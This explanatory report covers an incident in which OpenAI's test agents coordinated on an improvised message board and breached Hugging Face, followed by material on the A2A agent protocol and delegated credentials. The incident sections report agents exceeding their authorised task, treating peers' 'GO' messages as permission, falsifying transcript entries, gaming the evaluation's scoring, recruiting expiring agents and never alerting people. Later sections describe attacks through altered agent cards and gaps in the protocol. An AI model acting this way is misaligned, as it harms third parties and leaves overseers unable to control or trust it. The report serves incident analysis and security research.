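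Other cases went less well. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes of a risky proposal before going ahead, and others ignored requests to hold off. But a veto could work even after agents had gone far beyond their task. Two agents were working from a system that agents had already broken into when one proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. The other vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), and the first complied.

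Any agent could post under any name. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents posted keys, and they sent 429 signed messages that day. A signature could show that two messages came from the same agent, but not that the agent had any right to give orders. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

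Much of this work was based on a mistaken belief about how the test was scored. The agents had quickly found a way to produce the hidden data without using the specified flaw. But some had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers they had reached by the wrong route. The agents attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to get round this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not have. As with the invented contact list in the AI Village, a false belief spread through the shared record, although this one started from a real document.

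### What expiry changed

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues identified eleven main coordinators of the attack, all of which had ended by early that day. Activity then fell sharply.

The evidence that the network fell apart because it lost its leaders is weak. Wijk and colleagues also attribute the decline to the attack's failure to produce anything useful about the scoring. The founder's successor, which was not among the attack's main coordinators, seems to have lost interest in the attack because the agents it had assigned found no link between Hugging Face's systems and the programs they were being tested on. A smaller group will also send fewer messages, regardless of which agents have left. The investigators do not know why so many agents stopped together. They suspect that some outside process killed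 the agents before their budgets ran out, because agents from two batches with different starting times ended at once.

The agents that remained could still do serious damage. OpenAI's timeline shows that agents entered Hugging Face's private network late on 12 July and copied its source code early on 13 July, roughly a day after the mass exit. The attack ended the same day, when Hugging Face shut the agents out.

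The board remained in use after its first users were gone. A new coordinator was active on 13 July, and agents that later found the board also began signing their messages. On 19 July, agents found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's systems. These agents came from a different run and used a different research model from those that had begun the work.

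Deleting the shared record had not stopped the agents from coordinating either. Agents had used an earlier board on the same service since May, and OpenAI wiped that board on 6 July when rebuilding the service after an outage. Testing resumed the next day, and by 8 July agents had created a new board without any messages from the old one to guide them. The model itself had probably retained the behaviour. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the main research model. An operator that ends every agent and clears every file may get the same behaviour again if it starts new agents from the same model.

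The network also made use of its agents' expiry. Some experiments were likely to ruin the task of the agent that ran them, so the successor assigned recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer. One agent was told that its chances were already lost and that its sacrifice would "save hundreds". Other agents arranged for information to reach the board after they had ended. A threat to end an agent or withdraw its access would have had little effect on one that was about to expire anyway.

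### What people knew, and when

| Date in 2026 | What people saw or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team observes an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a test whose agents are using a board; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4 to 7 July | Agent activity brings down the shared service; OpenAI finds that agents had gained administrator access, rebuilds the service and resumes testing |
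| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts the attackers out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face connect their two investigations |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly acknowledges its models' role |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports |

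The first two rows matter most. By 27 June, OpenAI staff had seen agents using a message board on at least two occasions. On the second, they traced the alert to the test and understood that the agents were using the board. But the leaders who handled the outage a week later did not understand that the board existed or why it mattered. They treated the incident as a security fault, repaired it and restarted the tests. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, but wrote in a post the same day that they "should have".

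Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described thousands of actions carried out by a "swarm of short-lived sandboxes" (isolated computing environments). The company did not know which model was behind them. It considered a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or a freely available one without any, but did not mention that it might be another company's test. Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) says the company reported the attack to the police. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still identified the attacker only as an "AI agent framework".

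On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. Three days later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files their agents had stored. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it already had. This led the two companies to compare their evidence.

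### Attribution

Hugging Face and OpenAI each had only part of the record. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face had reconstructed about 17,600 actions, most of which had failed. From those logs, Hugging Face could see in detail what the attackers had done to its systems, but not who had started them. OpenAI could have identified the source, but it did not know there was a problem until its own alert on 19 July.

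Inside OpenAI, many separate workloads had used the same credential for the shared service, so the credential could not identify an individual agent. Wijk and colleagues used transcripts instead. They took 100 random messages from the board and traced 99 to an agent, 93 of them to the exact action that had sent the message, even though most of those agents had ended weeks earlier. This is much better than one might expect for a temporary network, and it was possible because OpenAI had kept nearly complete transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. The investigators found only small, obvious trials, but could not rule out better-hidden falsifications.

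The principal was easy to identify because OpenAI had started every agent, but it was harder to establish why the agents had acted. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the test. Wijk and colleagues' classification suggests that about 60% of the agents that joined in the busiest hour were mainly trying to understand the scoring, and about 30% were mainly trying to get solutions or other agents' records. No single agent caused the incident. The founder first suggested looking for access to Hugging Face, another agent found working credentials, and several others each extended the attack.

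### Authorisation

The agents' instructions allowed them to use one specified flaw in one program. Many recognised in their written reasoning that the attack went beyond this. One gave its reason for continuing as "task impossible, peers doing it". A small minority declined to take part.

Agents also accepted permission from each other. OpenAI describes one exchange in which an agent paused because its instructions did not cover Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted GO with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation and carried on. This is a confused deputy problem, but unlike the usual confused deputy, the agent had already worked out that it lacked permission. The agents on the board had no equivalent of Claude Code's warning about approvals claimed by sub-agents, and no user was available to ask.

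The investigators searched all their transcripts for agents that tried to alert a person. They found between three and six that considered it and none that tried. Some thought reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it. A few posted their concerns on the message board instead. OpenAI could easily have given the agents a clear way to report a problem or abandon an impossible task, although nobody knows how many would have used it.

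OpenAI says that communication between agents is not inherently a problem. It trains its models to delegate work through an official collaboration tool, and suspects that the unauthorised communication grew out of that training. The distinction between the two is reasonable, because agents using the official tool work on a shared task they were assigned, while the agents on the board had separate tasks and were supposed to work alone. But if OpenAI's suspicion is right, training a model to be a good sub-agent may also make it more willing to accept instructions from agents that have no right to give them. OpenAI acknowledges that its agents "are not thoroughly discerning about whom they collaborate with".

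### Supervision and evaluation

OpenAI had people on call, working alerts and the power to stop the tests, so supervision failed largely because people did not understand what was happening. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that close attention to agents' logs is "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running it on these tests.

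Stopping the agents also took time, and OpenAI could not immediately list everywhere they were running, even though it had created them all. The decisive alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began to stop the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down every workload that used the main research model's family. They then found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

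The incident also undermined the evaluation that produced it. ExploitGym is meant to measure what a single agent can do, but once agents shared answers and tools, its scores no longer measured that, and OpenAI didn't know. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached some milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have reached alone. They are less sure how much the coordination helped overall, because the agents never found the general way to cheat that they were looking for by 13 July.

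### The limits of the outside investigation

Wijk and colleagues had access that outsiders rarely get, including more than a thousand transcripts that OpenAI attested were unredacted. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, and the later visits changed their results considerably. Their first 285 or so transcripts contained only about 30% of the relevant agent activity. They could describe the agents' large projects properly only after OpenAI supplied about 1,200 more transcripts, some of which overlapped with the first set.

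OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions covering the models, their instructions, actions and reasoning, any concealment or collaboration, and the role of the test. The agreement excluded the message boards in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of its safeguards and the quality of its response. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say that no removal affected their conclusions except where they note it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits, and they acknowledge that METR's need for good relations with AI companies influenced some of their judgement calls.

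The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol agents analyse it, often with large trees of sub-agents. This is a further weakness in their method, because GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models under investigation. They caught it making errors and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out deliberate deception. The counts of messages and agents are fairly secure because several methods support them, but claims about motives deserve more caution.

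### From a test to deployed agents

In the test, agents with no common task or orchestrator built a working organisation within hours and kept it going as members came and went. This shows that such coordination is possible, but it cannot show how often customers' agents would do the same, because the main model was a research prototype, the usual safeguards were off, some budgets were far larger than any OpenAI sells, and many tasks had no legitimate solution.

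OpenAI has tried to measure part of the difference. In preliminary experiments after the incident, it found that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the software and instructions used in its products. This is a large improvement, but a network may need only one agent to open the way. Suppose that one agent in 100 would break into a shared system under test conditions, and that the safeguards reduce this to one in 10,000. If 10,000 such agents run independently, the chance that at least one breaks in is still

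1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.63.

The starting rate is invented, and the test agents shared a system, which agents belonging to different customers do not normally do. But a low rate for each agent does not by itself make a large group safe.

There are also signs that the behaviour does not depend on a hacking test. The first message that OpenAI has found dates from 12 May, when an agent in an ordinary training exercise was looking for a missing protein database file. Customers also use GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack, though with safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic looked into its own tests and found evidence that its models had breached real systems too, but those tests were also evaluations, so they reveal little about ordinary use. In September, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact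 from misaligned models* still described the July attack as the most severe activity of its kind that the company had identified.

### What OpenAI promised and what it has delivered

OpenAI first stopped the tests and withdrew the research model. In August, it announced that it had paused some training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold. Its technical report then set out longer-term changes. Some were already in force, including monitoring of models' reasoning in more training runs and tests. The report also lists unfinished work under "Changes made", including a tool to halt tests across the company and a system to end a test automatically if nobody responds to an alert. OpenAI is also training models to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stop safely when a task is impossible.

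Under its most specific new rule, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag a problem. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. A one-hour response would have been fast enough in July, when the agents took more than two days to get from their first message to Hugging Face's servers, but too slow for a network like the one in the pump delivery, which finished in nine minutes.

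OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Before making this calculation, it had used its findings from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. The result is therefore encouraging but weak evidence that they would catch the next incident, which may look different.

The latest account of progress, from 18 November, is EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). It reports that OpenAI now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools, which was still a goal in August. This is OpenAI's own claim, made while the European Commission was looking into the incident. The agreement with Wijk and colleagues had excluded the planned fixes from their investigation.

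## The Agent2Agent protocol

OpenAI's test agents improvised a message board because nobody had meant them to communicate. Companies that want their agents to deal with other companies' agents need an agreed way to do it. The Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, is a leading candidate. It lets an agent find an agent at another company, hand over a job, follow its progress and collect the result. The agent that hands over the job is called the client, and the agent that does it is called the remote agent. In the pump delivery, the client is the repair firm's transport sub-agent and the remote agent is the haulier's.

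Ghumare's *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1* reduces the protocol to four objects. The agent card describes an agent, the task is a unit of work, messages carry the communication between the two agents, and artifacts are the results. The rest of the specification mostly covers how to send these objects over the internet.

### From the agent card to the booking

The transport sub-agent must first find the haulier's agent. By default, a company publishes its agent card at a standard path on its web domain, where any client that knows the domain can look for it. A company can also share the card through a private registry, or a developer can enter it directly in the client's settings. Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, notes that the specification defines no standard interface for a registry, so A2A gives the sub-agent no standard way to search for hauliers. The repair firm would probably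 supply a list of approved hauliers.

The haulier's card might look like this, with the eight compulsory fields first:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| name | Haulier booking agent |
| description | Books road freight and files customs forms |
| version | 2.1.0 |
| supportedInterfaces | the agent's web address, message format and protocol version (1.0) |
| capabilities | streaming: yes; push notifications: no |
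| defaultInputModes | text |
| defaultOutputModes | text |
| skills | "Book carriage": finds a lorry and books collection and delivery |
| signatures (optional) | the haulier's cryptographic signature |

The card describes a service at a web address, and every instance the haulier starts there works under the same card. The card can stay online for years while each instance lasts four minutes. Another optional field gives the name of the company that provides the agent, which helps an investigator find the principal but not the instance that did the work.

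The client reads the card before it has any reason to trust the haulier. If someone substituted a false card, the client could send its order to the wrong address. A signature would expose the substitution, but only to a client that checks it. *Card Signing*, from the documentation of the agent-building framework AG2, treats signing a card and checking a signature as separate options, so a haulier can sign every card and still have clients that never check the signatures.

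Next, the sub-agent proves its identity by a method listed in the card and sends a message asking for the pump to arrive by Thursday. The haulier's agent can answer a simple question directly, but a booking takes several minutes, so it creates a task with its own ID. The task starts as "submitted" and moves to "working". It ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected.

The haulier's agent can also pause the task if it needs more information or authorisation. If the agent had been unsure whether the pump was new or returning from repair, it could have switched the task to "input required" and asked, which might have prevented the false customs form. The protocol doesn't ensure that an agent will recognise when it lacks information.

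The client can follow the task by checking its state at intervals or by keeping a connection open and receiving a stream of updates. Some agents can also send notifications to an address the client supplies, although this haulier's agent doesn't. When the task is complete, the client can retrieve a record such as this:

```
{
  "id": "task-7f3a",
  "contextId": "ctx-51",
  "status": {
    "state": "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED",
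    "timestamp": "2026-11-10T09:08:00Z"
  },
  "artifacts": [{
    "artifactId": "booking-1",
    "name": "Booking confirmation",
    "parts": [{
      "text": "Delivery Thursday 10:00. Customs form filed."
    }]
  }]
}
```

The context ID groups related tasks into one conversation. According to *Life of a Task*, part of the protocol's documentation, a task that has ended cannot restart. If the manager later wants delivery on Friday, the client has to open a new task in the same context and refer to the old one.

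The client can ask to cancel a running task, but the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* states that success is "not guaranteed", because the task may already have finished or reached a stage at which the agent cannot cancel it. Cancelling the booking in minute eight would also not withdraw a customs form that the sub-agent filed in minute seven.

### How A2A differs from the Model Context Protocol

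People often mention A2A together with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. MCP connects an agent to tools and data, such as a stock database or a calendar, while A2A connects agents to each other. The repair firm's purchasing sub-agent might use MCP to look up the pump's part number, while the transport sub-agent uses A2A to engage the haulier. The haulier's agent could then use MCP to reach its own booking system, and the repair firm would not see this.

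In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, Eon engineer Rachel Neriya Schifter explains how the cloud data company, which uses both MCP and A2A, chooses between them. A tool connected through MCP returns rows of data for the requesting agent to interpret. An agent reached through A2A decides which data to combine and how to define the quantity being asked about, then returns an answer.

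A company that uses MCP can supervise its agent by logging each request it makes to a tool and judging whether the request was sensible. With A2A, the company can log the job it handed over and the answer it got, but someone else's agent makes the decisions in between. The distinction is not strict, since what looks like an ordinary tool can have an agent behind it.

### Contract Net and FIPA

Delegation between programs is much older than language models. In 1980, the computer scientist Reid G. Smith published the Contract Net protocol, in which a manager program announces a task, other programs bid for it, and the manager awards a contract. A contractor could become a manager itself by dividing its task and announcing the parts, so the protocol allowed chains of delegation. But Smith designed it for programs that cooperated on a common problem, so a contractor had no reason to misrepresent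 what it could do.

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body founded in 1996, turned Contract Net into a standard exchange with separate message types for requesting, making, accepting and refusing proposals. A2A has no bidding round, so if the repair firm wants quotes from three hauliers, its sub-agent has to write to all three and work out from their replies which are binding offers.

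FIPA also required each agent to register with a management system on its platform, which tracked whether the agent was active, waiting or suspended. A2A tracks tasks and leaves each company to track its own agents. This suits temporary agents better, because one instance can end and another can continue the same task. But it leaves the protocol with no record of which instance did what.

FIPA also defined the meaning of messages partly by what the sender believed and intended. Munindar Singh, a computer scientist, objected in 1998 that no outsider could check this. A2A mostly avoids the problem by defining the states of tasks instead of agents' mental states, but the client usually still has to rely on the remote agent's own report that a task is complete.

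### What the client cannot see

A2A is designed to let agents work together "without needing to share their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations", a principle the specification calls opaque execution. This lets companies keep commercial information private. The reasoning of the haulier's agent, for example, might include the haulier's profit margin, the names of other customers or the lowest price it would accept. The haulier can also replace the model or reorganise its sub-agents without asking every customer to change their software. Eon wanted its customers to be able to connect agents whose source code Eon would never see, so it could not have used a protocol that required disclosure.

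This makes incidents harder to investigate. After the OpenAI incident, outside investigators at least had the agents' transcripts. In the pump case, A2A would give the repair firm its own request, the changes in the task's state and the booking confirmation. The firm could show that it had asked for a pump to be delivered, but not how "pump for repair job" became a false customs declaration. It might not have a copy of the form unless the haulier's agent returned it as an artifact.

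The task record may also be incomplete. It has a field for message history, but under the A2A specification the remote agent decides which messages to keep. Clients must not rely on finding important messages there unless the two sides have agreed on this separately. The sample record above is valid even though it has no history. The remote agent may also delete a finished task. A repair firm that wants evidence three weeks later should therefore save every message and update as it arrives.

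The haulier can still keep full logs and show them to a customs officer, so an agent that is opaque to its customers can be open to a regulator. But A2A lets the haulier choose what to keep, and the haulier has the most to lose if the logs show that it was at fault.

### When an agent disappears

If the transport sub-agent crashes in minute five, the haulier's agent continues with the booking, because the task does not depend on the client's connection. This is another case of the orphan problem, but here the orphaned agent belongs to another company, which may bill for the booking.

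Since version 1.0 of the protocol, the orchestrator can start a replacement sub-agent that asks the haulier for a list of running tasks and reconnects to the right one. Before this, "a client that lost its task IDs had lost the work", according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*, the second part of Ghumare's guide. The replacement receives the task's current state but may have missed messages sent while no client was connected.

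The list contains only the tasks the client has permission to see. If the haulier ties each task to the repair firm's account, the replacement sub-agent will find the booking, but it may not if the haulier ties the task to a credential that only the first sub-agent held. Giving every temporary agent its own identity makes attribution easier but can make this kind of recovery harder.

It is harder for the client to notice that the remote agent has disappeared. If the haulier's software starts a new instance under the same task ID, the client does not need to detect the loss. Otherwise, the task record may continue to show "working". The record has no field for a deadline or for a regular signal that the agent is still running, only an optional timestamp on the latest status, so the repair firm has to decide how long to wait.

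*A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) identifies a related gap in version 1.0, which sets no time limit on a paused task, so a task that needs an answer can wait forever. Temporary agents seem especially likely to cause this. If the transport sub-agent expires before the haulier's agent asks whether the pump is new, the question goes to a client that no longer exists. *A2ABreak* also reports that agents can delegate in a circle and end up waiting for each other.

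### Sub-agents behind the card

The haulier's card does not have to list the customs sub-agent, and the client might not find out about it during the task either. According to documentation from MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, each A2A agent that accepts work issues its own task and context IDs. When one agent passes work to another, the agent in the middle keeps the list that matches one set of IDs to the other. The original client never sees the IDs used further down.

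The repair firm would therefore have one ID for the booking, and the customs task, if the haulier also used A2A internally, would have another. Only the haulier could connect them. In a longer chain, an investigator would have to get the matching records from each company in turn, and could not trace the task past a company that had deleted its records. The repair firm can ask the haulier's agent to cancel, but it can't send that request to the customs sub-agent because it has no ID for it.

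Lotfi and colleagues found a similar gap in identity checks under A2A, where each agent verifies only the agent that contacted it directly. The customs sub-agent can establish that the haulier's agent sent the job, but not that the repair firm asked for it. Requests going back up the chain have the same problem. If an agent several steps away needs extra authorisation, its request can travel up to the manager. The manager then sees a request from the firm's own orchestrator and cannot reliably tell which agent needs the access or why.

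They propose that agents pass along a signed token that identifies the original principal and everyone in the chain. This would work only if all the agents supported it, so they want it in the protocol and not left to each developer. They reported the problem to A2A's maintainers, who are working on it with them.

### Eon's experience in production

Eon's report is useful because it describes a working system, including what went wrong. The company's assistant, Buzz, answers questions about customers' cloud systems, sales records and support cases. A main agent passes each question to a specialist agent. About 20 specialists run inside the same service, so the main agent can reach them with an ordinary function call. Eon moved a few out of the service and connected them through A2A. One holds credentials that Buzz should not have, and another manages the data definitions that answers depend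 on. Customers can also connect their own agents.

The agent card helped most. A customer's administrator pastes in an agent's address and credentials, Buzz fetches the card, and the next question can go to the new agent without any change to Eon's software. However, Buzz chooses between agents based on each agent's own description of its abilities in its card. Eon added a switch that lets administrators restrict an agent to users who ask for it by name. Eon also checks every address it receives, to stop outsiders from using Buzz to reach its internal systems.

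A2A had no standard place for the identity of the person asking, which was its most serious gap for oversight. At Eon, that identity affects the answer, because "active customer" can mean different things to different teams and regions. Without it, the remote agent would treat every question as coming from Buzz. Eon works around this by writing the user's identity into the context ID, which the remote agent reads.

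Putting it in the context ID is risky. Version 1.0 advises clients not to make up their own context IDs unless they know how the remote agent will handle them. Lotfi and colleagues found that the protocol does not assign contexts an owner, so it does not stop one client from starting a task in another client's conversation. Eon's design has some protection because the remote agent reads data with the user's own access token, so the ID alone does not grant access. But Eon acknowledges that the method works because it controls both agents. The repair firm and the haulier could use it only if they first agreed on the format and trusted each other to fill it in honestly.

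Eon also found that answers included too little information about their origin for a second person to check them, so it wrote an extension to carry more. Schifter reports three further problems in production but says Eon would choose A2A again. The foundation that hosts the protocol published the report on its website, and it would probably have been less keen to publish a story of failure. The report also covers only one company's experience with version 0.3, which Eon was still using five months after version 1.0 came out.

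### How stable the text is

Google announced A2A in April 2025. In June, it transferred the protocol to a new project at the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software (Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc, 2025, *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation*). The project's other founding members included Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Salesforce. IBM's competing Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A that August. Version 1.0 of A2A followed on 12 March 2026.

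In August 2026, the protocol moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP, as a "Growth Stage" project. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) suggests that bringing the two protocols together could help companies combine agents and tools from different suppliers. The new foundation operates under the Linux Foundation, as A2A already did, so the move matters more for coordination with MCP than for independence from Google, which A2A already had on paper.

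Version 1.0 changed so much that, according to Ghumare, almost every guide from 2025, including Ghumare's own, is now wrong in its details. Software libraries took time to support the new version, and the JavaScript one reached version 1.0 only in July. Later updates should be easier for developers because the specification now keeps old names valid until the next major version. By November, 1.0.1 was the stable version and 1.1 was nearly ready. The specification is still inconsistent about when an agent must respond to a new request. One passage requires an immediate response, while another requires the agent by default to wait until the task ends or pauses.

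A stable specification also does not guarantee that companies will settle on Agent2Agent. *The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) lists several other protocols for finding agents, identifying them and carrying their messages, one of which appeared this summer. David Mooter, an analyst at Forrester, told Branscombe that organisations are engaged in a "land grab".

### Who uses it

The best-known adoption figure comes from a Linux Foundation press release, *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). It reports that more than 150 organisations support the protocol and that it is in production use in supply chains, finance, insurance and IT operations, but it gives no figures for the number of deployments or the tasks they handle. Support does not necessarily mean production use. Google already had more than 50 partners when it announced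 A2A, more than a month before the first numbered release, so those partners cannot all have been using it in production.

The evidence that the tools are available is better. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) reports that Google, Amazon and Microsoft have all built support for A2A into their cloud services. A company that already rents computing from one of them can therefore try A2A cheaply, though the announcement gives no count of companies that have.

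A much lower figure also circulates, that only 5 of 22 AI firms use A2A. It appears in a picture caption in Rijo's November article on PPC Land, a news site about online advertising. The caption doesn't identify the firms or define "use", so the figure can't be compared with the 150. If the 22 are advertising companies, the low share might reflect that industry's habits. Rijo notes that the reference agents from IAB Tech Lab, an advertising standards body, rely mainly on MCP and use A2A for conversational queries.

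Counts of public agent cards are firmer, but they differ. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues found 310 valid cards. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, a catalogue from the directory APIs.io, lists 421 providers with a card, rates 258 of them conformant, and concludes that "the format is fragmenting faster than it is spreading".

The catalogue's ratings don't support that conclusion very well. Its stated standard is version 1.0, yet it marks cards down for using the field "supportedInterfaces", which version 1.0 requires. It also expects the protocol version at the top level of the card, whereas version 1.0 puts it inside each interface. Some of the 124 cards that failed may therefore be among the most up to date. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues, by contrast, probably excluded many working agents that still published cards in the older format, because their check required all eight compulsory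 fields of version 1.0.

Either way, there are hundreds of public cards, and none of these figures measures traffic. A card may belong to an agent that nobody has ever contacted, and a company like Eon can use A2A every day between agents that no public search would find.

### Independent security tests

Lotfi and colleagues at Purdue University and the University of Texas at Dallas tested the text of the protocol rather than software that implements it. They used language models to turn version 1.0 into 929 statements and then into a map of 37 states and 76 possible moves between them. They searched the map for harmful sequences that the rules allow and found 16 candidates. Expert reviewers confirmed 11, rejected four because existing rules prevented them, and found that one was a duplicate.

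All 11 flaws remain even if every party follows every rule and turns on every optional protection, including signed cards. Developers can add safeguards that the protocol doesn't require, so the study cannot show how many real deployments are vulnerable. For three of the flaws, the researchers also built mathematical models and checked them by computer. In each case, the computer found a way to break the security property under the existing rules, but found none after the researchers added their proposed fix.

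Guirao Aguilera and colleagues tested a defence against misleading cards by having nine language models judge the 310 public cards. Human reviewers had labelled 27 of these suspicious and one malicious. GPT-5.5 matched the reviewers' labels most closely. It flagged 25 of those 28 cards but also about 14 of the 282 harmless ones, so more than a third of its warnings were false alarms. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged all 28 but also almost half of the harmless cards, which would make it useless for choosing a haulier automatically.

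The results were better when the researchers inserted known attacks into real cards. The best judge detected 97% of the altered cards and wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals. On a separate set of invented cards, detection ranged from 25.8% to 92.3% depending on the model. Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested, so the best available judge may now do better. But because detection varied so widely between models, a company that adopts this kind of check still has to test the particular model it plans to use.

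Other groups have tested A2A systems in the laboratory. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues cite an experiment in which altered agent cards redirected orchestrators to an attacker's address, and a benchmark, A2ASecBench, that covers six kinds of attack, two of them through agent cards. In their own study, reviewers and models judged only the text of each card and did not test the agents. An accurate description of a haulier's booking service would therefore pass as harmless, even if the agent behind it then filed false customs forms.

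## Short-lived credentials and delegated authority

Before the haulier books anything, the repair firm's transport sub-agent has to prove that it is authorised to make the request. The simplest solution would be to give the sub-agent an account like an employee's, but such accounts change slowly. Someone approves the account when the employee joins, the employee confirms sign-ins on a phone, and someone closes the account when the employee leaves. If the firm arranged 40 deliveries a day with four agents each, it would open 160 accounts a day, or 40,000 in a year of 250 working days, and use each for a few minutes.

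Companies usually give long-running software a service account instead, with a key stored in the program's settings. If all four agents share one account, it needs every permission any of them might need, so the site sub-agent could order pumps as well as book unloading slots. The logs would show only the shared account, which is why OpenAI could not use credentials to tell its test agents apart in July. A thief could also use the key until someone changed it.

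The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote in August 2026 that many of these problems "have plagued identity management systems for decades", and recommended building on existing identity standards. Artis, who wrote an open design for agent credentials, puts more emphasis on what is new, and argues that companies should design credentials for short-lived, unpredictable agents while they have few old systems to replace. The two positions are compatible, because existing standards already contain most of what is needed to identify a running program, give it a credential for one task, narrow the credential's permissions at each hand-over and let it expire.

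### Proving which program is running

A sub-agent that started ten seconds ago has no password, but the platform that started it can confirm its identity. Security engineers call this method workload identity, a workload being a running program. Software on the machine checks where the new program is running and which file it started from. If these details match a rule that an administrator has written, the software gives the program a signed identity document that soon expires. The administrator writes one rule for each kind of agent and never has to register individual instances. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that NIST is considering SPIFFE, an open standard for such documents, and SPIRE, software that issues them, among other tools for a project on agents.

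This is harder between companies, because the haulier's systems have no record of the repair firm's agents. Campbell's *Workload Authorization Grant* (2026), written with engineers from Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere, proposes that the haulier's administrator configure its system once to trust the repair firm's platform. The platform would then sign a statement naming each agent, and the haulier's system would not reject an agent merely because it was new. Identifiers would never be reused, so anyone reading the logs later could tell which entries belonged to the same agent. But the proposal covers only agents that act on their own behalf, so the manager's authority would have to be delegated some other way.

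People can also easily confuse a program with a running copy of it. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that engineers discussed this problem in November at a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. If the identity document names only the program, every customs sub-agent the haulier starts will present the same name. Several sub-agents may also run inside one program, and the platform will then identify them as a single workload. The document also doesn't show what an agent has read, and a malicious message can change an agent's behaviour without changing the program file that the platform checked.

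### The pump delivery in four tokens

OAuth, the standard behind the screen that asks whether an application may see your calendar, lets a person grant limited access without sharing a password. An authorisation server records the grant in a token, which the application shows to the calendar service. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, extended this in January 2020 so that a program can exchange one token for another that suits the next step. RFC 8693 is the nearest existing standard to the signed chain that Lotfi and colleagues want for A2A.

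In the pump delivery, the manager signs in and the repair firm's authorisation server gives the orchestrator a token. In minute 1, the transport sub-agent asks the same server for its own token. Its request contains a subject token, which represents the person the sub-agent acts for, and an actor token, which represents the sub-agent itself. The subject token is the orchestrator's token, which names the manager, and the actor token is the identity document from the platform. The request also states where the sub-agent will use the new token (the audience) and what it wants permission to do (the scope).

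The server checks both tokens, applies the firm's rules and issues a new token that names the manager as the subject and the sub-agent as the actor. Without an actor token, the result would be impersonation, and the haulier would see only the manager. A firm that wants to know later which agent acted should therefore have its server refuse requests that lack an actor token.

The haulier's two agents repeat the procedure at the haulier's own authorisation server, which the haulier must have set up to accept the repair firm's tokens. Three exchanges produce four tokens in all:

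| Token | Holder | Where it works | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | orchestrator | repair firm's services | order, pay, book-slot, book-transport |
| 2 | transport sub-agent | haulier's booking service | book-transport |
| 3 | haulier's agent | haulier's internal services | book-transport, file-declaration |
| 4 | customs sub-agent | haulier's customs service | file-declaration |

The contents of the fourth token might look like this:

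```
{
  "iss": "https://auth.haulier.example",
  "aud": "https://customs.haulier.example",
  "exp": 1794301680,
  "sub": "manager@repairfirm.example",
  "scope": "file-declaration",
  "act": {
    "sub": "customs-subagent-5",
    "act": {
      "sub": "haulier-agent-41",
      "act": {
        "sub": "transport-subagent-2",
        "act": {
          "sub": "orchestrator-1"
        }
      }
    }
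  }
}
```

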